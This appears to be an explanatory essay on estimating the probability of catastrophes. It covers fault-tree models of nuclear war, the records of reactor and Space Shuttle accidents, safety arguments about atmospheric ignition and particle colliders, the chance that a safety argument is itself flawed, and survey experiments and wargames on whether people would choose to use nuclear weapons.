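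Some steps, such as a launch in response to a false alarm, had effectively never happened. For these, Barrett and colleagues started from the same assumption as Laplace's rule. If people had faced two false alarms and launched in response to neither, the average estimate of the chance of a launch at the next one would be 25%.

If there were fewer false alarms in the past than Barrett and colleagues assumed, there were fewer chances for a mistake, but also less evidence that officers handle alarms correctly, so the estimated chance of a mistake per alarm goes up. Halving the number of alarms in the model therefore does not halve the estimated risk of war.

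Barrett and colleagues gave each input a range of values instead of a single figure. They drew 10,000 sets of inputs at random from these ranges and calculated the annual risk for each. They considered two cases, one in which leaders could launch by mistake at any time and one in which they could do so only in a crisis.

| | Mistaken launch possible at any time | Mistaken launch possible only in a crisis |
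|---|---|---|
| Mean annual risk | 2% | 1% |
| Median annual risk | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% interval | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |
| Median if both countries keep missile submarines far from each other's coasts | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Median if both countries lower their alert level half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The top of the first interval is 350 times the bottom, and the top of the second is 5,000 times the bottom. Barrett and colleagues name the four inputs that contribute most to these wide ranges: how long leaders have to decide, how many second-level alarms occur, whether an apparent attack comes from land or from submarines, and how likely leaders are to launch in response. Engineers can estimate missile flight times and officials can count alarms, but there is hardly any evidence about how likely leaders are to launch. The risk of nuclear terrorism is also very uncertain, but this hardly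 affected the result because ordinary false alarms are so much more common.

The mean is about twice the median in the first column because a few sets of inputs give very high risks. Someone who wants a single credence for the coming year should use the mean, which weights those high risks by their probability. But if the annual risk has been roughly constant, values above about 4% are hard to believe, because there has been no nuclear war since the Soviet Union's first test. Barrett and colleagues warn that their total might instead be too low, because the model omits many ways for the system to fail. They advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends than to any particular value.

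### Fourteen scenarios without probabilities

Hellman modelled one path, and Barrett and colleagues modelled a few. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) tried to include all the paths to nuclear war. They found 14 interrelated scenarios in two main groups, those in which a government knowingly strikes first and those in which it strikes first but mistakenly believes it is retaliating. The scenarios also differ in whether a crisis or a conventional war comes first, whether leaders intend to escalate, and what causes a false belief, such as a technical fault, a military exercise or a terrorist bomb. Baum and colleagues also compiled 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war and matched them to the scenarios.

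They did not estimate probabilities, because they thought doing so would require considerable guesswork and the results would probably be quite wrong. To turn the incidents into probabilities, they would have to know how close each one came to war, and they cited Tertrais's disagreement with Lewis and colleagues about this.

In one model, a state launches a nuclear attack when its inclination to use its weapons rises above a threshold. A frightening crisis raises the inclination, and a cautious leader has a higher threshold. Accounts disagree about whether the captain of the submarine B-59 crossed his threshold in 1962. If historians cannot settle this for one captain on one afternoon, they are unlikely to be able to measure inclinations and thresholds for whole governments over decades.

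Baum and colleagues were right not to invent numbers, but they list policy questions that depend on the probabilities, including how ready to launch nuclear forces should be. High alert is meant to discourage a deliberate attack, but it also makes an accidental launch more likely. A government choosing an alert level has to compare these two risks, even if it never writes down a figure. The two models also show a trade-off between completeness and precision. Hellman could calculate a range because he left out nearly every path to war, while Baum and colleagues included so many that they lacked evidence for most of the branches.

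### Reactors and the Space Shuttle

Nobody can check these models against a record of nuclear wars, but reactors and spacecraft have failed often enough to give some idea of how accurate such estimates are. The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was one of the first to apply fault trees and event trees to a whole engineered system. Its team, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. The study's summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with the danger from meteorites.

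In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. The group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

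Reactors around the world had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years by March 2011, when a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. At the study's estimate of one melted core per 20,000 reactor-years, we would expect about 0.7 in that time. Five cores melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima. If these meltdowns had been independent, the chance of five or more would be about 1 in 1,000. But the three at Fukushima had a common cause, because the tsunami flooded the backup power for all of them. If we count accidents instead of reactors, the chance of three or more is about 4%. The actual rate was about four times the estimate if we count accidents, and about seven times if we count reactors. This is a rough test, because the study covered American reactors and Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design.

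The study did better at identifying the main sources of danger. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The accident therefore fit the study's ranking of dangers much better than the regulators' ranking.

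The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 flights, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 274 years and expected to lose one. The fleet flew 135 times and lost two shuttles, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*. The chance of at least two losses in 135 flights is 39% at the engineers' rate and about one in a million at the managers'. Since Feynman collected these estimates after the first loss, the 110 later flights are a fairer test. The chance of at least one loss in those flights was 67% at the engineers' rate and 0.1% at the managers'.

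Even the engineers may have been too optimistic about the early flights. NASA analysts later reassessed the programme with a full step-by-step model and put the risk of the first flights at around 1 in 10.

In both accidents, a known problem went further than it had before. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on flights before *Challenger*, and foam had fallen from the fuel tank on many flights before *Columbia*. This supports Hellman's argument that partial failures are evidence about complete ones. In 1990 the risk analysts Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck examined the tiles that protected the shuttle from heat, and found that about 15% of them accounted for about 85% of the risk from tile failure. They had recognised falling insulation as a hazard, but the foam that fatally damaged *Columbia* hit a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing, which their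 study of tiles did not cover.

Estimates for nuclear war are likely to be less accurate than those in the reactor study. Rasmussen's team had failure records for valves, pumps and pipes. A government, unlike a reactor part, may also change its behaviour because an opponent has read the analysis.

### Missing paths and comparisons between policies

The main objection to all these models is that they leave out the paths nobody has thought of. Each missing path makes the total too low, and nothing in the model shows by how much. The National Academies committee did not claim that its seven classes of scenario were complete, and told analysts to include every class they can envision. Its second report, in 2024, set a stricter standard, saying that a reliable analysis needs a realistic and "in principle complete" description of the possible paths. No analyst can know that a list of ways to start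 a nuclear war is complete. The committee also cites the strategist Thomas Schelling's warning that people tend to treat an unfamiliar possibility as an improbable one.

Defenders of the method reply that its main use is to find weak points and compare remedies. Hellman thinks that using it to reduce the risk of nuclear war is at least as important as using it to estimate the risk. The National Academies committee partly agreed, concluding in 2023 that relative risks may be more useful to decision makers than absolute ones, and easier to explain. It called the policy relevance of an overall figure for nuclear war "unclear". It saw more promise in narrow questions about which much is known, such as whether a command system's communications work or how reliable a country's stockpile is.

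A model's comparison of two policies can be more reliable than its estimate of the total risk, because some errors affect both policies equally and cancel out. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, keeping missile submarines away from the other country's coast reduces the median risk more than lowering alert levels half the time, whether the model assumes that mistaken launches can happen at any time or only in a crisis. If, under every condition, the true chance that leaders would launch were a tenth of what the model assumes, all the risks would be a tenth as large, but keeping submarines away would still reduce the risk more, and by the same ratio.

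Errors that affect only some paths do not cancel out. The model covers mistaken attacks but not deliberate ones. Lowering alert levels half the time reduces the median annual risk of a mistaken war from 0.9% to 0.5%. If it also raised the annual risk of a deliberate attack by more than 0.4 percentage points, it would increase the overall risk. Barrett and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by assuming that the other side could not reliably detect when the alert level was lower, and so could not time an attack to exploit it. That may be right, but the fault tree provides no evidence for it. The National Academies committee made the related point that analysts generally need an absolute risk before they can calculate a relative one.

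Paths missing from a model therefore weaken its rankings as well as its totals, though usually by less. Ranking two remedies for the same kind of false alarm is fairly safe, but ranking false alarms against deliberate attacks takes nearly as much knowledge as estimating an overall total. The reactor study suggests that such models can still be useful, since it drew attention to small leaks and operators' mistakes even though its total was probably too low.

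The National Academies committee's second report found that the US government had many analyses of particular threats and weaknesses, but few of the overall risk of nuclear war or nuclear terrorism. The committee noted that each agency's assessments may suit its own needs but limit consideration of the overall risk. The Department of Homeland Security uses probabilistic risk assessment for nuclear terrorism. For nuclear war, the main exception was a tool at US Strategic Command, which oversees American nuclear forces. Analysts there use it to assess the risk that deterrence will fail with each nuclear-armed adversary, and they update their assessments every day. The commander summarises the results in a weekly report to the secretary of defense, and officials briefed the president on them at least twice early in the war in Ukraine.

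The tool is qualitative, so it does not produce a probability. According to the National Academies committee, the tool's scope rules exclude minor conflicts, new technologies such as cyber weapons and artificial intelligence, and inadvertent or accidental launches. Analysts have known about accidental launches for decades, but the tool leaves them out because of how the government divided up the work.

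## Calculations that say a catastrophe cannot happen

Models of the path to nuclear war are weakest where they have to predict a decision. Some other feared catastrophes depend only on physics, and physicists have calculated that they cannot happen. These calculations can be excellent evidence, but the reasoning could always contain a mistake. If a calculation puts a risk at one in a billion, a mistake in it may be far more likely than the catastrophe.

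### Would a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss nuclear bombs. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether an explosion could heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. The energy released might heat more air and cause more fusion until the reaction spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, did a calculation and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", as he told Horgan in a 1991 interview (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*).

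Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a fuller argument in a classified report in 1946, the year after the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain how it works. Hot nitrogen nuclei collide, and some of them fuse and release energy. The nuclei also pass energy to electrons, which emit X-rays. Air is transparent to X-rays, so this energy escapes and can no longer heat the nitrogen. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the two rates at each temperature:

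safety factor = rate of energy loss by radiation ÷ rate of energy release by fusion

If the factor is above 1, the air cools faster than fusion can heat it, and the reaction dies out.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that every collision energetic enough to overcome the nuclei's electrical repulsion would cause fusion, and that each fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the yield of the most energetic reaction they thought likely to be common. The safety factor still stayed above 1 at every temperature, though it fell as the air got hotter, to a low of 1.6 at just over 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees.

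No bomb could heat enough air to the temperature at which the margin is only 1.6. Nuclear explosions heat the air to a few million degrees, and nitrogen nuclei hardly ever fuse at that temperature. The particles released by fusion would also travel about 57 metres before giving up their energy, so a bomb would have to heat a sphere of at least that radius. Heating just the nitrogen nuclei in such a sphere to 10 MeV would take roughly 18,000 megatons, the energy of nearly a million Trinity bombs.

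The report ended by noting a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way than the analysis covered. It called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory basis in experiment.

Physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory did some of that work in the 1950s, when they used a new accelerator to measure nitrogen fusion. They found it less likely than the report had assumed. One of them, Alexander Zucker, later said that for security reasons nobody had told him directly why the measurements mattered. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated what it would take for a bomb to set off a reaction that spread through the oceans. They found that the water would need twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it has, and that the bomb would have to release 20 million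 megatons.

The 1946 report left out the reaction in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s, weapons tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. The reaction had no effect on the energy balance, but its omission shows that even a careful report can miss something that bombs do to nitrogen. In Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth’s atmosphere on fire?* (2024), Wiescher said that people involved in the early tests did not know how reliable their models were, and that in hindsight the models were "pretty good".

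### Compton's three in a million

Many accounts of the Trinity test include a figure for the risk of igniting the atmosphere. It comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003), Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the bomb if the chance of global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

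Nobody has found a sound derivation of either number. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did not give a probability, and we cannot calculate one from their safety factor alone. A factor of 1.6 means that radiation removes 60% more energy than fusion supplies. To turn that into a probability, they would have had to say how likely each of their assumptions was to be wrong, and by how much.

Bethe gave two explanations of the figure. He wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, but in 2000 he told Kent through a colleague that Compton had made the number up on the spot. Kent infers that Compton probably did give the figure, because he apparently never corrected the interview, even though it made him look willing to gamble with everyone's lives. If so, we can learn from the figure what risk Compton was prepared to accept during the war, but not how large the risk was.

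### The reaction missing from Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it released 15. They had counted on the lithium-6 in the fuel to produce tritium, which fuses easily, and had treated the lithium-7 as inert. But fast neutrons from the explosion also split the lithium-7, which produced more tritium and much more energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

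*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses Castle Bravo as an example of a model that failed although its underlying theory was sound. The bomb's designers were among the best physicists in the world, and they knew that a mistake could kill people.

If Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had underestimated the energy from fusion by the same factor of two and a half, they would have been wrong about the energy balance at 10 MeV, where their margin was only a factor of 1.6. They would still have been right about real bombs, which are much cooler, because at those temperatures radiation removes energy thousands of times faster than fusion supplies it. They had also chosen assumptions that made the danger look worse, whereas the designers of Castle Bravo were trying to make an accurate prediction.

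People can also go wrong by applying a correct result to new conditions. In 1940 J. Harrington told readers of *Scientific American* not to worry about a nuclear chain reaction. The online essay *Don't Worry* describes his evidence, a French experiment in which uranium atoms released neutrons when they split. The neutrons moved too fast to split many other atoms, so the reaction died out. The French physicists warned that this might hold only for their experiment, but Harrington wrote that most scientists thought it was very likely true in general. Within a few years engineers had built reactors that slow neutrons and bombs made of plutonium, which fast neutrons can split.

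The essay suggests that a negative result is a good guide to new conditions if nobody can change the factors that matter, or if the result extends smoothly beyond the tested range. The argument about the atmosphere does well on both criteria. Bomb designers cannot change what air is made of, and the 1946 calculation covered temperatures thousands of times higher than bombs produce.

### Cosmic rays and particle colliders

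Around 2000, similar fears arose about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, and later about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva. These machines smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Critics worried that a collision might trigger vacuum decay, create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or produce "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert every nucleus they touched into more of the same.

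A collider's own safety record could never show that it is safe. Sixteen years without a disaster would rule out only annual risks above about 17%, at the 95% confidence level. Physicists therefore turned to the much longer record of cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have struck the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years. Many of these collisions are more energetic than any in a collider. If such collisions were dangerous, the Moon and the stars should not have survived.

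The comparison is not exact, because when a cosmic ray hits the Moon, whatever it produces keeps moving fast and might pass straight through. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so the products can be nearly at rest and have more time to react with the matter around them. Arnon Dar and colleagues dealt with this by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets from these collisions, and newly forming stars would absorb them. If strangelets were dangerous, they would destroy stars, and astronomers would see more stellar explosions than they do. Wit Busza and colleagues relied on the survival of the Moon.

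| Evidence | Assumptions | Upper bound on the risk from ten years of RHIC | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival of the Moon | Least cautious | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Survival of the Moon | Most cautious | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Rate of stellar explosions | Rapid destruction of the Earth | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Rate of stellar explosions | Destruction over a billion years | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |

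The last column multiplies each bound by a world population of 6 billion, as Kent does. He stresses that all these figures are bounds on the risk, not estimates of it. They are consistent with a risk of zero, and he accepts that the risk is zero if current physical theory is correct.

Physicists have misread their own bounds on the risk that a collider destroys the Earth. Dar and colleagues concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years", but their bound was 1 in 500 million a year, which allows a high probability of destroying the Earth over that period. In their first draft, Busza and colleagues described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the phrase after Kent objected, and said that their case rested on theoretical arguments against dangerous strangelets.

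The Moon's survival is also weaker evidence than the bounds suggest. Busza and colleagues' figures correspond to a risk at which we would expect one dangerous strangelet to have formed on the Moon in its lifetime. Even at that risk, there would be a 37% chance that none had formed, so the Moon could easily have survived by luck. To meet the usual 95% standard, each bound from the Moon would have to be three times higher.

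### How low must a bound be?

To decide whether a bound is reassuring by itself, Kent suggests supposing that the true risk equals the bound and asking whether we would still go ahead. At 1 in 50 million, the expected number of deaths is 120. Kent thinks no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He argues that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly killing the expected number.

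He then compares the bounds with British policy on radioactive waste, which did not accept a risk above one in a million a year of an accident that would kill about five people. To be equally strict about an accident that would kill 6 billion, we would have to keep the risk below about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, one in a million billion. If we also count the people who might live over the next billion years, the limit falls to about 10⁻²².

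Alvaro de Rújula, who led CERN's panel on the question, called it "absurd" to multiply a bound on the risk by the world's population. It would be absurd as a prediction of how many people will die, but Kent is asking how much risk the bound leaves open. Other critics said Kent had ignored the benefits of the research. He concedes that benefits could justify taking a risk, but says they could not justify calling it negligible. Some people at the laboratories had considered an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction would be acceptable if it were smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent replies that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

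The strictest of these limits are hard to use because nobody can show that a new experiment has less than a 10⁻²² chance of causing a disaster. Kent admits that his figure for future generations comes from a crude calculation, but his practical proposal does not depend on it. He wants governments to agree on an acceptable risk before an experiment, with advice from people who have no stake in running it.

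### When the argument itself may be wrong

The bounds assume that the reasoning behind them is correct. Ord and colleagues show how to allow for argument failure, the possibility that it is not. Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The catastrophe can happen when the argument is sound, with probability P(X|A)P(A), or when it is flawed, with probability P(X|not A)P(not A). The argument cannot be both sound and flawed, so we can add the two:

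P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose that it is one in a billion. Ord and colleagues suppose that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is:

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The estimated risk is now about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the calculation is flawed. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly change this estimate. If the report had put the risk at 10%, the same doubts would have barely changed it.

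To judge how likely an argument is to fail, Ord and colleagues divide it into theory, model and calculation:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age shows how a theory can fail. He calculated from the Earth's heat that it was between 20 and 40 million years old, but nobody then knew that radioactive decay keeps producing heat inside it. A model can fail even when the theory is adequate, if the scientist leaves out something important, such as the lithium-7 reactions in Castle Bravo or a path to war in a fault tree. A calculation can also fail through a simple slip, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

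There are no good statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues look at other kinds of work. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. According to a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. In hospitals, where mistakes can kill, about 1 to 2% of drug doses are wrong. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Ord and colleagues conclude that 1 in 1,000 is not an unreasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake in a simple calculation.

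Dar and colleagues needed about 30 steps for their argument about RHIC. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, there would be a 0.3% chance of at least one error, which is over a million times their bound on the yearly risk. Their argument did have a gap, because they had not allowed for the observation selection effect. Tegmark and Bostrom published a correction when RHIC had been running for about five years.

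Hospital dosing errors may not tell us much about errors in physics, because several experts read a collider safety report closely, while a nurse on a busy ward may have to work out a dose in a minute. The comparison also counts every error, although many would not change a conclusion. Tegmark and Bostrom's correction, for example, made RHIC look safer, with a risk below one in a trillion a year. The error rates are therefore good evidence that experts make mistakes, but weaker evidence of how often a mistake hides a real danger.

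### Objections to the formula

If an argument is uncertain, the risk could be lower than reported as well as higher. Ord and colleagues agree that this is true in general, but a risk of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. Almost any value of P(X|not A) will exceed one in a billion and raise the total. A flaw in an estimate like Hellman's 1% a year for nuclear war could easily make it either too high or too low, and the formula gives us no reason to raise it.

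A more troubling objection is that no argument could reassure us, since any argument might be flawed. Ord and colleagues reply that independent arguments can reduce this doubt. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million.

They praise a 2008 study of black holes at the LHC, by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, for working this way. It has three layers:

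1. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once.
2. If they did not evaporate, cosmic rays would have been making them for billions of years. Those with an electric charge would have stopped inside the Earth, which is still here. Only black holes that quickly lost their charge could have passed through harmlessly, and this is hard to reconcile with their failing to evaporate.
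3. If stable, uncharged black holes did exist, they would either grow too slowly to threaten the Earth within its natural lifetime or have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

The three layers are not fully independent, because a serious mistake about gravity could make all of them wrong. Still, the third relies on old stars that we can observe and was designed for the case in which the theory of evaporation is wrong.

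Critics have also said that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to cause a disaster, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, so the two risks cancel out. They accept that their own argument might be flawed, but if there were a 90% chance that we should take safety reports at face value, the risk in their example would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

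### The number nobody knows how to find

The hardest term to estimate is P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues concede that for the LHC "we really have very little idea" what it should be. In their example, society is willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The LHC would then be acceptable only if P(X|not A) were below 0.15%. They consider it too bold to assume such a low value without a substantive argument, and conclude that the safety report should not be treated as final.

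A physicist could reply that 0.15% is far too high, because finding a mistake in a safety report would only return us to what we believed before we read it. A strangelet could destroy the Earth only if strange matter were stable, some of it had a negative charge, the collider produced it, and it survived and kept growing. Each of these seems unlikely, but we need to know how unlikely they are together, without relying on theories that we have just supposed might be wrong.

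Past cases do not settle it either, because the estimate depends on which experiments we count. If we count atmospheric ignition, RHIC and the LHC as three experiments that people feared would destroy the world, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 20% chance of destroying it, which nobody believes. Counting every physics experiment makes the chance tiny, but nearly all of those experiments were nothing like the ones people feared.

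The choice affects the answer enormously. This table keeps the reported risk at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

We can therefore use the formula to see which claims a safety report has left undefended, but not to find the true risk from a collider. A reader who accepts the figure of one in a billion must give reasons to believe either that the argument is almost certainly sound or that a flaw in it would hardly change the risk.

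The same test applies to nuclear command systems. Suppose an engineer calculates that the risk of an unauthorised launch is one in a billion a year. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 100 chance that the analysis is flawed and that, if it is, the annual chance of a launch is 1 in 1,000. The risk is then about 1 in 100,000 a year, ten thousand times the calculated figure. But here there is some evidence about what happens when the analysis is wrong. Engineers can test locks and communications, and historians can study cases like the submarine B-59, whose nuclear torpedo had no lock and whose captain could not reach Moscow.

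## Wargames and experiments on the decision to use nuclear weapons

Every model of the path to nuclear war requires an estimate of the probability that a leader would order a launch, and there is hardly any evidence on which to base one. Researchers can't run randomized experiments on real crises, but they can put people in imaginary ones. They can vary the scenario, such as how many soldiers would die in a war, the information, such as whether a government knows that its communications are vulnerable, and the weapons available. They can also assign players to roles and teams at random.

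Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, except for the detail the researcher changed. If 20% of one large group and 50% of another choose a nuclear strike, that change is probably the cause. Whether a president would respond to the same change is a question of external validity, the extent to which a result holds outside the experiment.

### Principle or calculation

Some scholars explain the absence of nuclear war since 1945 by a "nuclear taboo", a norm so strong that people regard using these weapons as unthinkable. Others think leaders have judged nuclear weapons less useful than the alternatives. If there is a taboo, support for a nuclear strike should stay low even when the strike would work much better than a conventional one.

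In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) tested the American public's aversion to using nuclear weapons. Respondents read about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear weapon. When a nuclear and a conventional strike each had a 90% chance of destroying the laboratory, about one respondent in five preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike had only a 45% chance, about half did. Press and colleagues concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and judges them mainly by their military usefulness. People who opposed a nuclear strike mostly feared that it would set a precedent for other states to attack the United States or its allies. They were also weighing consequences, but their fear of a precedent does not disappear just because a nuclear strike would work better.

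### A strike on Iran

Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino then moved the choice that President Truman faced in 1945 to a fictional war with Iran. As War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* summarizes the design, Iran has started the war and killed more than 10,000 American service members. The president can continue the ground war, in which another 20,000 Americans would die, or attack a major Iranian city to force a surrender. Some respondents read about a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 civilians, others about one that would kill 2 million, and others about a conventional attack that would kill 100,000. According to Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*, all respondents said whether they preferred the attack to the ground war and how much they would approve if the president went ahead with it.

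Fewer than half of the respondents preferred the nuclear attack that would kill 2 million people, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, but just over 59% would have approved of it. Approval was about the same for the attack that would kill 100,000. At a talk reported by The Harvard Crimson (2017), Scott Sagan called the difference in responses between the two death tolls statistically insignificant "but politically, I think, very significant". Sagan and Valentino concluded in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* that most Americans put the lives of their own troops and victory in the war above the lives of foreign civilians. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war* quotes their judgement that public opinion is unlikely to be "a serious constraint" on a president. The approval answers support that judgement better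 than the preference answers do, because the public can accept an attack that it would not have chosen.

Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, used the same scenario to test how much the number of American deaths matters. In 2024 they surveyed 2,957 American adults, randomly assigning about 200 to each of fourteen versions. When the scenario gave no figure for future American deaths, 13.8% preferred a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 Iranians. When continuing the war would kill 40,000 Americans, 50% did. Given the group sizes, the true rise is probably between 28 and 45 percentage points. Support for an attack that would kill 2 million Iranians rose less, from 14.8% to 35.9%. Until American deaths reached 8,000, support differed little between the attack that would kill 100,000 Iranians and the one that would kill 2 million.

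Support also depended on how the story described the same benefit. More people supported an attack that would cut American deaths from 8,000 to zero than one that would cut them from 20,000 to 12,000, although both would save 8,000 lives. Later in the survey, Slovic and colleagues offered everyone a choice between two nuclear attacks, one that would kill 100,000 people and one that would kill 2 million. They expected the comparison to make the smaller attack look better, but support for it did not rise among people who had at first seen only that attack. Of these people, 31.6% chose it at first and 28.2% chose it when they could compare the two, while 4% chose the larger one. Among people who had at first seen only the larger attack, however, total support for a nuclear attack rose once they could choose the smaller one. An adviser who opens with an extreme plan might therefore make a smaller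 nuclear attack easier to accept.

A poll average is a poor guide to what one president would do, because people differ so much. Slovic and colleagues asked about eight attitudes they took as signs of a wish to punish, such as support for the death penalty. People who held five or more were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear attack as people who held one or none. Women supported the attacks more than men did in all ten groups that read a figure for American deaths and could reduce it to zero, but less than men did in the two groups that read no figure.

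Americans are not unusual in their support for nuclear use. A researcher reported in Lawfare that between 37% and 54% of respondents in survey experiments in the United States and India supported nuclear use, even when a foreign country carried out the attack. None of the targets in those scenarios had nuclear weapons, and neither did Iran in Sagan and Valentino's scenario. These surveys are therefore evidence about attacks on countries that cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons. They are much weaker evidence about a crisis between the United States and Russia, in which nuclear retaliation might destroy the troops and cities that a strike was meant to save.

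### Games for officials

In a wargame, players take the parts of governments in an imagined conflict, and umpires work out the results of their decisions. Each side's decision changes what the other side faces, whereas a survey respondent makes a single choice with no consequences. The American military has long run such games as seminars, in which officials and officers argue over a crisis for several days. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied the records of 26 American games from 1958 to 1972 and found that the players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents that had none. This differs from the survey results, and Pauly's players were much more like the people who would advise a president than the survey respondents were.

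The most famous game of this kind is Proud Prophet, which the Pentagon ran in June 1983 with about 200 participants. The economist Thomas Schelling designed it, and the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff secretly took part. The best-known account is in the strategist Paul Bracken's book *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012). In his telling, the American side used a few nuclear weapons in the hope that the Soviet side would stop. The Soviet side retaliated instead, and the war escalated, with half a billion people killed in the initial exchanges. Bracken credits the game with turning officials away from plans for limited nuclear war.

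Outsiders can check only some of this because the Pentagon blacked out many passages in the report it released on the game. Even a complete record would describe only one game. The Soviet players were Americans acting on what they thought Soviet leaders would do, so their retaliation shows what American experts expected and is only indirect evidence of how Moscow would have acted. But a plan for limited war assumes that the other side will read a small attack as a signal to stop. If experts who know the plan well do not react that way when they play the enemy, its planners have good reason to doubt it.

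### Games with hundreds of players

A game that takes 200 people two weeks cannot be repeated many times. Suppose players use nuclear weapons in 10% of games, and adding a new weapon to their arsenals raises this to 20%. A researcher would need about 200 games with the new weapon and 200 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard.

Andrew Reddie, Bethany Goldblum and colleagues built an online game, SIGNAL, to reach numbers like these. Three players each run a fictional country, and two of the countries have nuclear weapons. Players trade, build up their economies, threaten each other and fight. The arsenals include low-yield nuclear weapons in only some of the games, so researchers can compare how often players use nuclear weapons with and without them. Supporters of low-yield weapons have long argued that they make a threat of retaliation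 more believable, while critics say they make nuclear use more tempting. The online format limits realism, since a volunteer at home may know little about nuclear strategy and lose nothing when a fictional country is destroyed.

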